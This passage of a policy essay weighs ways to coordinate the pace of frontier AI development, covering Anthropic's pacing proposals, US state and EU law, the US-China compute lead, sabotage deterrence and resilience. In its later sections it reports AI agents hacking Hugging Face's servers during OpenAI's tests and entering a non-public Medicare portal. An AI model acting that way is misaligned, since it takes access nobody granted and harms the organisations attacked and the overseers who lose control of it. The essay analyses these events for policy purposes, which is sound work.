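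METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Karpf further support. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern in a race, but the public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust as a result. In METR's favour, it was free to reveal that the redactions were important, and it published a finding that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

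The November principles answer part of the objection. They would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block training or release, which would supply some of the force Karpf finds missing. They would also require a wait several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. Even so, a limit on every leading developer could help preserve Anthropic's place among them.

Karpf's alternative, in the newsletter summary *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is to enforce strict rules and hold companies liable when their products hack websites, so that companies slow down to avoid ruinous fines. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. Fines come after the damage, and no fine could compensate for a catastrophe. Karpf argues more convincingly that officials, not chief executives, should decide how fast is safe.

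### How much Anthropic has promised

In September, Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. The other two steps depended on rivals and governments, so the company could call for a slower pace without slowing down. Eight weeks later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which made the gap between the company's call and its own pace more obvious.

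Amodei can reply that no company can coordinate alone and that Anthropic has since acted on its own, with the 14-day wait and the delayed training run. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) points out that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days it recommends unless its competitors do the same. Häggström thinks that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

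A company would behave this way whether it sincerely wanted a common pace or wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Even a sincere company would avoid a long wait on its own, because it would lose customers while the others remained free to continue. A better test will be whether Anthropic supports a binding 60-day wait once legislators draft one, and whether it keeps to its own 14-day wait when a rival is about to overtake it.

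### Whether pacing is enough

Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If six more generations of models separate the first runaway self-improvement from a system that nobody can control, a 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days. Häggström chose six for illustration and thinks it may well be too many.

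Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and agrees that evaluators and mandatory tests would help. Lifland disagrees about how long alignment will take, expecting it to need many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China would allow. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

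Lifland also prefers limiting the compute that companies use for AI research over rules that depend on whether safety has kept up with capabilities. The science of risk assessment is still immature, so officials applying such rules would face disputed judgements about almost every advanced model.

Amodei still rejects a halt, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Amodei also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought so. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than argues for it. Good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that does not show that they would control much more capable ones.

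Even if one accepts that belief, the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the American lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland's estimates suggest that the proposed waiting period would use up only part of that lead, but would provide only part of the extra time. To gain the rest of that time without being overtaken, the United States would also have to slow China, by restricting its access to chips or by persuading it to join.

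## The case for national rules first

If American companies agreed on a pace of development, Chinese developers would still be free to overtake them. People who favor national rules first accept that risk for now. They want each government to pass enforceable laws for the developers it already governs, and they expect those laws to make a wider agreement easier to reach and keep.

Many supporters of national rules also support other measures. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Groups that share a goal can still disagree about whether Congress or diplomats should act first.

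### Why begin at home

The letter argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Anthropic, for example, could redact the evidence that METR found most informative, and a company that never invites evaluators reveals even less. A government can demand the same information from every developer and penalise those that refuse.

Disclosure was inconsistent while it was voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of the seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute is not neutral, but the California Legislature similarly found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that not all developers were reporting consistently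 or sufficiently.

Another argument is that a government must be able to inspect its own companies before it can make promises about them to other countries. If the United States promised China that no American company would train a model beyond a certain size, federal officials would need to know who was training what, and on which chips, to keep that promise. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September raises the same problem. American officials can warn China only about incidents they know of, and no federal law on frontier AI requires developers to report them. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on but does not have to.

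That shows why domestic powers are necessary, but not that they must come before negotiations. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the law implementing it in 1998. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly require members to create the agencies they lack. Still, negotiators would have a better idea of what to offer and ask for if their country's inspectors had already worked inside AI companies.

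### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models used only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

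With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The act also bars them from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

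These duties make previously voluntary commitments legally enforceable, since a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. But the company still decides how strict that framework is, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that just qualifies as large.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to CSIS, the final version adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, but does not protect whistleblowers. The shorter deadline could matter in an incident that unfolds within days, as the OpenAI-Hugging Face attack did.

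### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models took at least 10^23 operations to train must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If training took at least 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office, which oversees these rules, can move a model trained with fewer operations into the upper tier if it judges that the model poses a systemic risk.

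The act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Developers that sign the code commit to outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. The code also covers dangers that American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but the resulting delay applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for those systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

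The table compares these rules with Illinois's SB 315, which state legislators approved in 2026.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, with the same disclosure |
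| Illinois, SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required of signatories, with exceptions |

### How standards spread without a treaty

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six American state bills, the EU code and the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Under all nine, developers are to adopt and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks, though no treaty required this. The same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft many of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Most of the state bills also took their compute threshold from a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

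Some standards spread better than others. According to CSIS, the bills that became law were mostly modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Legislators in California and New York removed requirements for outside evaluation, although experts rate audits among the most effective measures. The comparison also includes no Chinese law, so it is better evidence that standards can spread among the United States and its allies than that they would spread to a rival.

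Critics of national rules object that companies face different requirements in each place. The compute threshold for the EU's upper tier is a tenth of the one in California's law. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and about 15 more above only the EU's. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

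Governments could reduce the duplication by accepting one another's audits and evaluations, as Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* proposes. A model that passed an approved test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. This would work only where the requirements were similar. Illinois law requires an outside evaluation, for example, so the state could hardly accept a developer's own assessment from California instead.

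### Testing with the power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic had earlier supported transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. It had also learned from its own voluntary framework that a rigid list of requirements could lead a company to spend most of its effort on the least important ones. Amodei thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had since made the risks concrete enough for binding rules.

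His proposal is modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report incidents promptly.

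Aviation is a useful comparison because regulators do not simply take a manufacturer's word that an aircraft is safe. But an approved aircraft design stays largely the same, whereas a model can gain abilities when users retain it or connect it to new tools. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of crash investigations, while AI evaluators are still working out what to test. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a decision to block one is effective only before release.

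A rule about releases would also miss some dangers that arise before release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Amodei's November principles would address many of these dangers because they cover internal use.

Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. Events in 2026 support this concern. According to CSIS, the White House considered a compulsory review of new models after Mythos appeared, then settled in June for a voluntary one. The same month, the government used export controls to stop anyone who was not a US citizen from using two of Anthropic's models. Five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and unclear standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government can evidently block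 access to a model without a testing law, but when it does, companies and the public have little idea what standard it is applying.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei proposes. Much of the disagreement is about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. A federal minimum that states can exceed would add to California's rules, but a uniform national standard could replace them with weaker ones.

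In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Six senators responded with a bill to repeal the order, described in *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* from the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

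Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to combine federal duties with some pre-emption. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, but not state laws on how people use AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower pre-emption and strong audit provisions in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. The bill is still in House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

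Senate negotiators discussed giving AI developers a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking these steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of September, talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said they did not yet agree on a bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

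On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate bill on mandatory review, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection is enough to block a bill under this procedure, so Cruz's is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it. The leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord the same day.

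Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, so Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to survive but considers a federal standard possible, along with tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. President Trump could still veto a bill, so supporters will probably need some Republican votes or his agreement.

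### What voters chose

Supporters of national rules can point to public opinion. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
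| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led standards or company-led standards | 62% to 24% |

The descriptions of the options probably helped the standards win. According to the institute's summary, the standards would require companies to adopt safety and security measures against extreme risks, including "preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control". The no-regulation option put all the responsibility on users. A respondent could easily have chosen the standards because they wanted to prevent bioweapons, without having any view on audits or compute thresholds, and the summary mentions no drawbacks to the standards.

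Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. When the only alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted a ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. This may also explain why 68% backed a pause and a ban on superintelligence in a poll cited by the Team Human campaign, while 66% here preferred standards to a ban. Many people may accept a ban but prefer regulation.

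Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, so this group might accept pre-emption of state rules as part of a federal law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. None of the reported choices compared national law with an international agreement, so the poll shows support for binding rules but not which kind voters want first.

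### Foreign developers and smaller firms

National law has limited reach. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it uses, wherever the company is based. A foreign company that wants American or European customers has a reason to comply, but neither California nor the EU can inspect what a Chinese company builds and uses at home.

Compute thresholds may exempt some foreign models. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute that would bring it under California's law and about a third of the threshold for the EU's upper tier. The EU's AI Office could still place such a model in the upper tier, but Californian officials have no similar power.

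Supporters can reply that most of the leading developers are American, so American law would cover much of the immediate danger. This argument weakens as Chinese companies catch up. Amodei would add a coalition of democracies that adopt compatible standards, share advanced chips with each other, and deny them to other countries. That might persuade some governments to adopt the same rules, but national regulation would then have become a form of international coordination.

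Some people also worry that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors, which have fewer lawyers and engineers to handle compliance. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this. California reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The industry group NetChoice also told reporters that the audits and data-sharing rules in the June draft could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, as ArcaMax reported.

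Exempting smaller firms is also risky, because a small company may build a dangerous model. Large companies can also gain an advantage while legislators are drafting the law. If the final rules match what the leading developers already do, those developers have little to change, while a new rival has to build the same procedures from scratch once it grows past the threshold.

### Whether law can keep up

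Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 15 months after the veto, and California still moved faster than Congress. In June, Amodei judged that early government action was at least a year behind the technology.

Legislators can shorten the delay by writing broad duties into the law and letting officials update the details. The EU did this when it allowed the AI Office to designate models below the compute threshold. But companies may distrust that discretion after the confusion of 2026. Lawmakers removed a provision from an early version of SB 53 that would have had the attorney general propose rules for dangerous developers behind the frontier, even though the rules would have needed a further vote by the legislature.

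## The case against giving coordination priority

A binding limit, an agreed pace and stronger national laws would all restrain the companies building the most advanced AI. Two groups of critics think restraint is the wrong place to start. One group expects AI to become so powerful that democracies must build it first and stay ahead. The other expects it to spread gradually, as electricity did, and wants societies to focus on coping with it.

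### A lead as protection

The case for a national lead rests on what a hostile government might do with the technology. In June 2026 Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing one without it would be like marines facing medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the advantage is that large, a democracy that slowed down alone would be taking a serious risk.

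Some supporters also see a lead as a way to make AI safer. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country one or two years ahead would have months to spend on an alignment problem, whereas a country two months ahead would have to press on. The essay *2028* argues that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now, and that this lead would help them engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

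A lead provides this margin only if the leading country is willing to give up part of its lead. If engineers asked for a six-month delay, the fear of China that justified building the lead would remain, and a president who had promised to win might well refuse. Being ahead would also protect nobody if the leading country's own system escaped control. The argument for building a lead is therefore stronger as a response to misuse by a rival state than as a response to loss of control.

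### What the Trump administration has said

The day after Amodei called for slower development in September, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with President Xi's.

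Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News that companies worried about their own technology could stop without anyone forcing them, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Anthropic later decided to delay a training run, which shows that a company can do some of this alone. But his advice does not address competitive pressure, the main complaint of the employees who signed the July statement.

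In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned that overregulation could make the US lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Any delay appears more dangerous when the lead is that small.

### How large the American lead is

The United States is furthest ahead in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated how much power the Horinger buildings could use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and which chips the buildings held from Huawei's sales figures. Horinger came to the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 36,000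 to 141,000), roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Comparing two sites does not show the balance between the two countries, since China could spread its chips over more places, but estimates of the national totals still heavily favour the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). The gap in new supply is even wider, as Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the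 US, this is the one advantage* that China's growing electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. However, extra power is of limited use without chips.

The gap between models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes open-weight models' scores on a single index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had done as well. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. The delay falls to 52 days if it is measured to 23 October, when customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI, which uses its own capability index, and *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, both report longer gaps.

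| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
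| Chinese companies behind American ones | 6 to 9 months | Freedom Frequency |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models look better on tests their developers can study in advance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true lead is therefore probably longer than 93 days, but all of these estimates are far shorter than the one or two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

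### Chips, theft and construction

A country with seven to nine times the compute might expect to be further ahead. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Chinese companies have exploited loopholes in export controls and copied American models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Supporters of an American lead therefore want to stop both.

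People who want America to win in AI have disagreed about how strict its chip export controls should be. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the administration argued that exports would increase American companies' market share while keeping the hardware lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The administration was judging success by America's share of the world market, while the Council was judging it by America's share of the world's computing power.

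By November 2026 policy had moved towards restriction. A new rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres that use advanced chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies now need a licence. So do most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

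The early effects suggest the rule matters. Parekh relays reports that Moonshot had obtained most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and has scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Anthropic and OpenAI have also policed distillation much more aggressively since September. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that stopping distillation completely could widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six. This is a forecast by people with reason to worry, and Chinese companies have responded to scarcity before by using chips more efficiently.

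Theft could undo all of this, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training run without needing the chips that produced it. Parrack cites RAND's 2024 finding that frontier developers were not on course to secure themselves against state-backed attackers, and concludes that nobody can rely on the American lead until they are.

Supporters also want AI infrastructure built faster. The administration has backed the $500 billion Stargate infrastructure project and ordered quicker federal approval of data centres, Ifeng reports. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure.

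### Whether the leader could afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the United States should stay ahead but denies that this rules out pacing. Parrack proposes capping the compute that companies use for frontier research while they keep deploying their existing models. Parrack thinks the lead that matters is in chips, and that slower research would leave it intact.

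Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China and an American project each use half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces, and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. Extra chips also speed up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down considerably before falling behind.

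The calculation treats American compute as a single pool, but rival companies own it. China might combine its chips in one project while American companies duplicate one another's work. Parrack considers this objection and the danger that export controls fail during the slowdown. Better security and tighter controls would therefore make pacing less risky, so people such as Amodei can consistently support both pacing and these measures.

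### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Being ahead might also provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It has four steps:

1. One state sees that a rival is close to AI that could give it lasting dominance, or that could escape its control.
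2. The first state expects to lose in either case, so it has more reason to sabotage the project than to wait.
3. It has a range of means, from spying and covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks on power or cooling and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.
4. The rival knows this and does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not recommending attacks. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on how responses would escalate, and build data centres away from cities.

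Deterrence fails if a state cannot tell what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out, because large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies have weak defences against foreign intelligence services. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. Even with inside access, METR could only roughly estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI failed to act on some warnings from its own systems. A foreign agency would often know less than the company, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

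*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a carefully maintained system would prevent escalation, since states have many options short of missiles. But if developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* argues would be dangerously unstable. This is a particular problem for supporters of a lead, because the security they want against theft would also make the milder forms of sabotage harder.

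### What supporters of a lead could accept

Supporters of a lead in AI can accept much coordination as long as it does not slow the leader. Kratsios considered talks with China essential and thought the two countries could work productively on avoiding shared risks. The incident channel agreed in September fits this view, as would a joint ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The strategy also includes cooperation among allies, because export controls fail if any country that supplies chips or machinery does not take part. Even MAIM needs some agreement between rivals about which projects are out of bounds.

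A shared limit on training is much harder for them to accept, because it would mean giving up the advantage in compute. It is unclear from the events of 2026 whether keeping that advantage is worth forgoing a shared limit. Moonshot's difficulties suggest that chip controls can hurt a competitor, but Kimi's scores show that a large advantage in compute had produced only a short lead. The most serious failures of control that became public were at American companies, and a longer lead over China would not have prevented any of them.

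### AI as a normal technology

People who want societies to adapt to AI start by doubting that anyone is about to win a race. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this view. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning that it will change the world over decades, as people and institutions learn to use it, and that people can keep control of it throughout.

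Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. New methods can appear quickly, but adoption depends on how fast organisations change. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can kill people are likely to change even more slowly.

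They also distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power over the world. People decide which accounts, machines and budgets the system can use. Engineers can give it only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong. In their view, a model may exceed human ability at many tasks without being any closer to taking over.

They therefore reject policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. These policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few developers whose mistakes would affect everyone. Models may also be the wrong place to apply restrictions. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, whereas an email provider can check the message and its sender for signs of fraud.

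MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They prefer measures that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their objection to using one number to justify a treaty is reasonable, but it does not show that the danger is small, because an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high.

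### How the view fares after 2026

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident fits parts of this account. Ordinary precautions, such as better isolation and a quicker response to warnings, would probably have limited the attack. A supporter of adaptation could reasonably call the incident an engineering failure that can be remedied with better engineering.

The incident is harder to reconcile with the distinction between capability and power. The agents got access to Hugging Face's servers by hacking, so hacking ability, at least, can let a more capable system acquire power that people did not grant. It was not an isolated case. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity, and that its agents also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

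Recursive self-improvement raises a different problem. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic is in methods, so it does not contradict a forecast of slow adoption elsewhere. But AI research has the fewest obstacles to adoption of any field, because a developer can use a new model on its own code the day the model finishes training. Progress inside AI companies could therefore become very fast while hospitals and law firms change slowly.

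Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for this possibility in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025 with Lifland and other forecasters who expected much faster change. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting. They thought a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They also agreed that very capable general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

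The statement shows that this camp could easily accept some of the coordination agenda, including incident reporting between companies and countries, and outside evaluators who can see how a developer uses its models internally. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be more contentious, because it restricts development before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* was written to oppose policies like MIRI's cap on training.

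### Building resilience

Resilience means the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divided the possible measures into those that help people avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it once it happens, and those that repair the damage. Against a cyberattack on a water supplier, for example, the government might punish attackers, the supplier might fix its software, and engineers might keep manual controls ready. None of these measures depends on which company or country built the model.

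In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed timing this work around an "adaptation buffer". When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few companies have it, but as costs fall, it spreads to anyone who wants it. The buffer is the time in between, which governments can use to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread forever.

By Raschka's method, several leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind at launch, which gives some idea of how long a buffer might last. A software company may be able to fix a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not, and a vaccine factory takes far longer to build. If the buffers are this short, adaptation needs to begin before the ability appears, or the buffers need to be longer. Restricting releases or slowing development would lengthen them, so people who support resilience have a reason to support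 some pacing as well.

Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 include a programme of this kind. For biological threats, The Decoder lists screening by companies that make DNA to order, early warning systems, protective equipment and faster development of countermeasures. For cyberattacks, the company wants support for critical infrastructure operators that lack money or staff, and wants AI to be used to repair old and open-source software. It admits that its ideas about loss of control are much less developed, and they cover little more than being able to detect AI systems that have gone astray and shut them down.

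The main weakness of resilience as a complete alternative is that nobody knows how a society would recover from an AI system it could no longer shut down. The measures that would make a water system safer or a hospital better prepared are known, and they would be worth having even without AI. Resilience therefore deserves more weight from those who fear misuse than from those who fear loss of control.

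### Who an agreement would leave out

Some critics think coordination would be dangerous because it would give a few companies and governments control over everyone else's access to AI. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies and can worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Frazier also reports that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden.

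Frazier would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier and add sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. An agreement between companies could also expire unless renewed. But incidents the following summer provided some of the evidence that Frazier, writing in January, had found lacking.

Developers of open-weight models have the more basic objection that many safety rules assume a company can monitor its users and withdraw a model. A rule requiring either would amount to a ban for them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power among those allowed full access to the models and deprive the rest of society of the means to defend itself.

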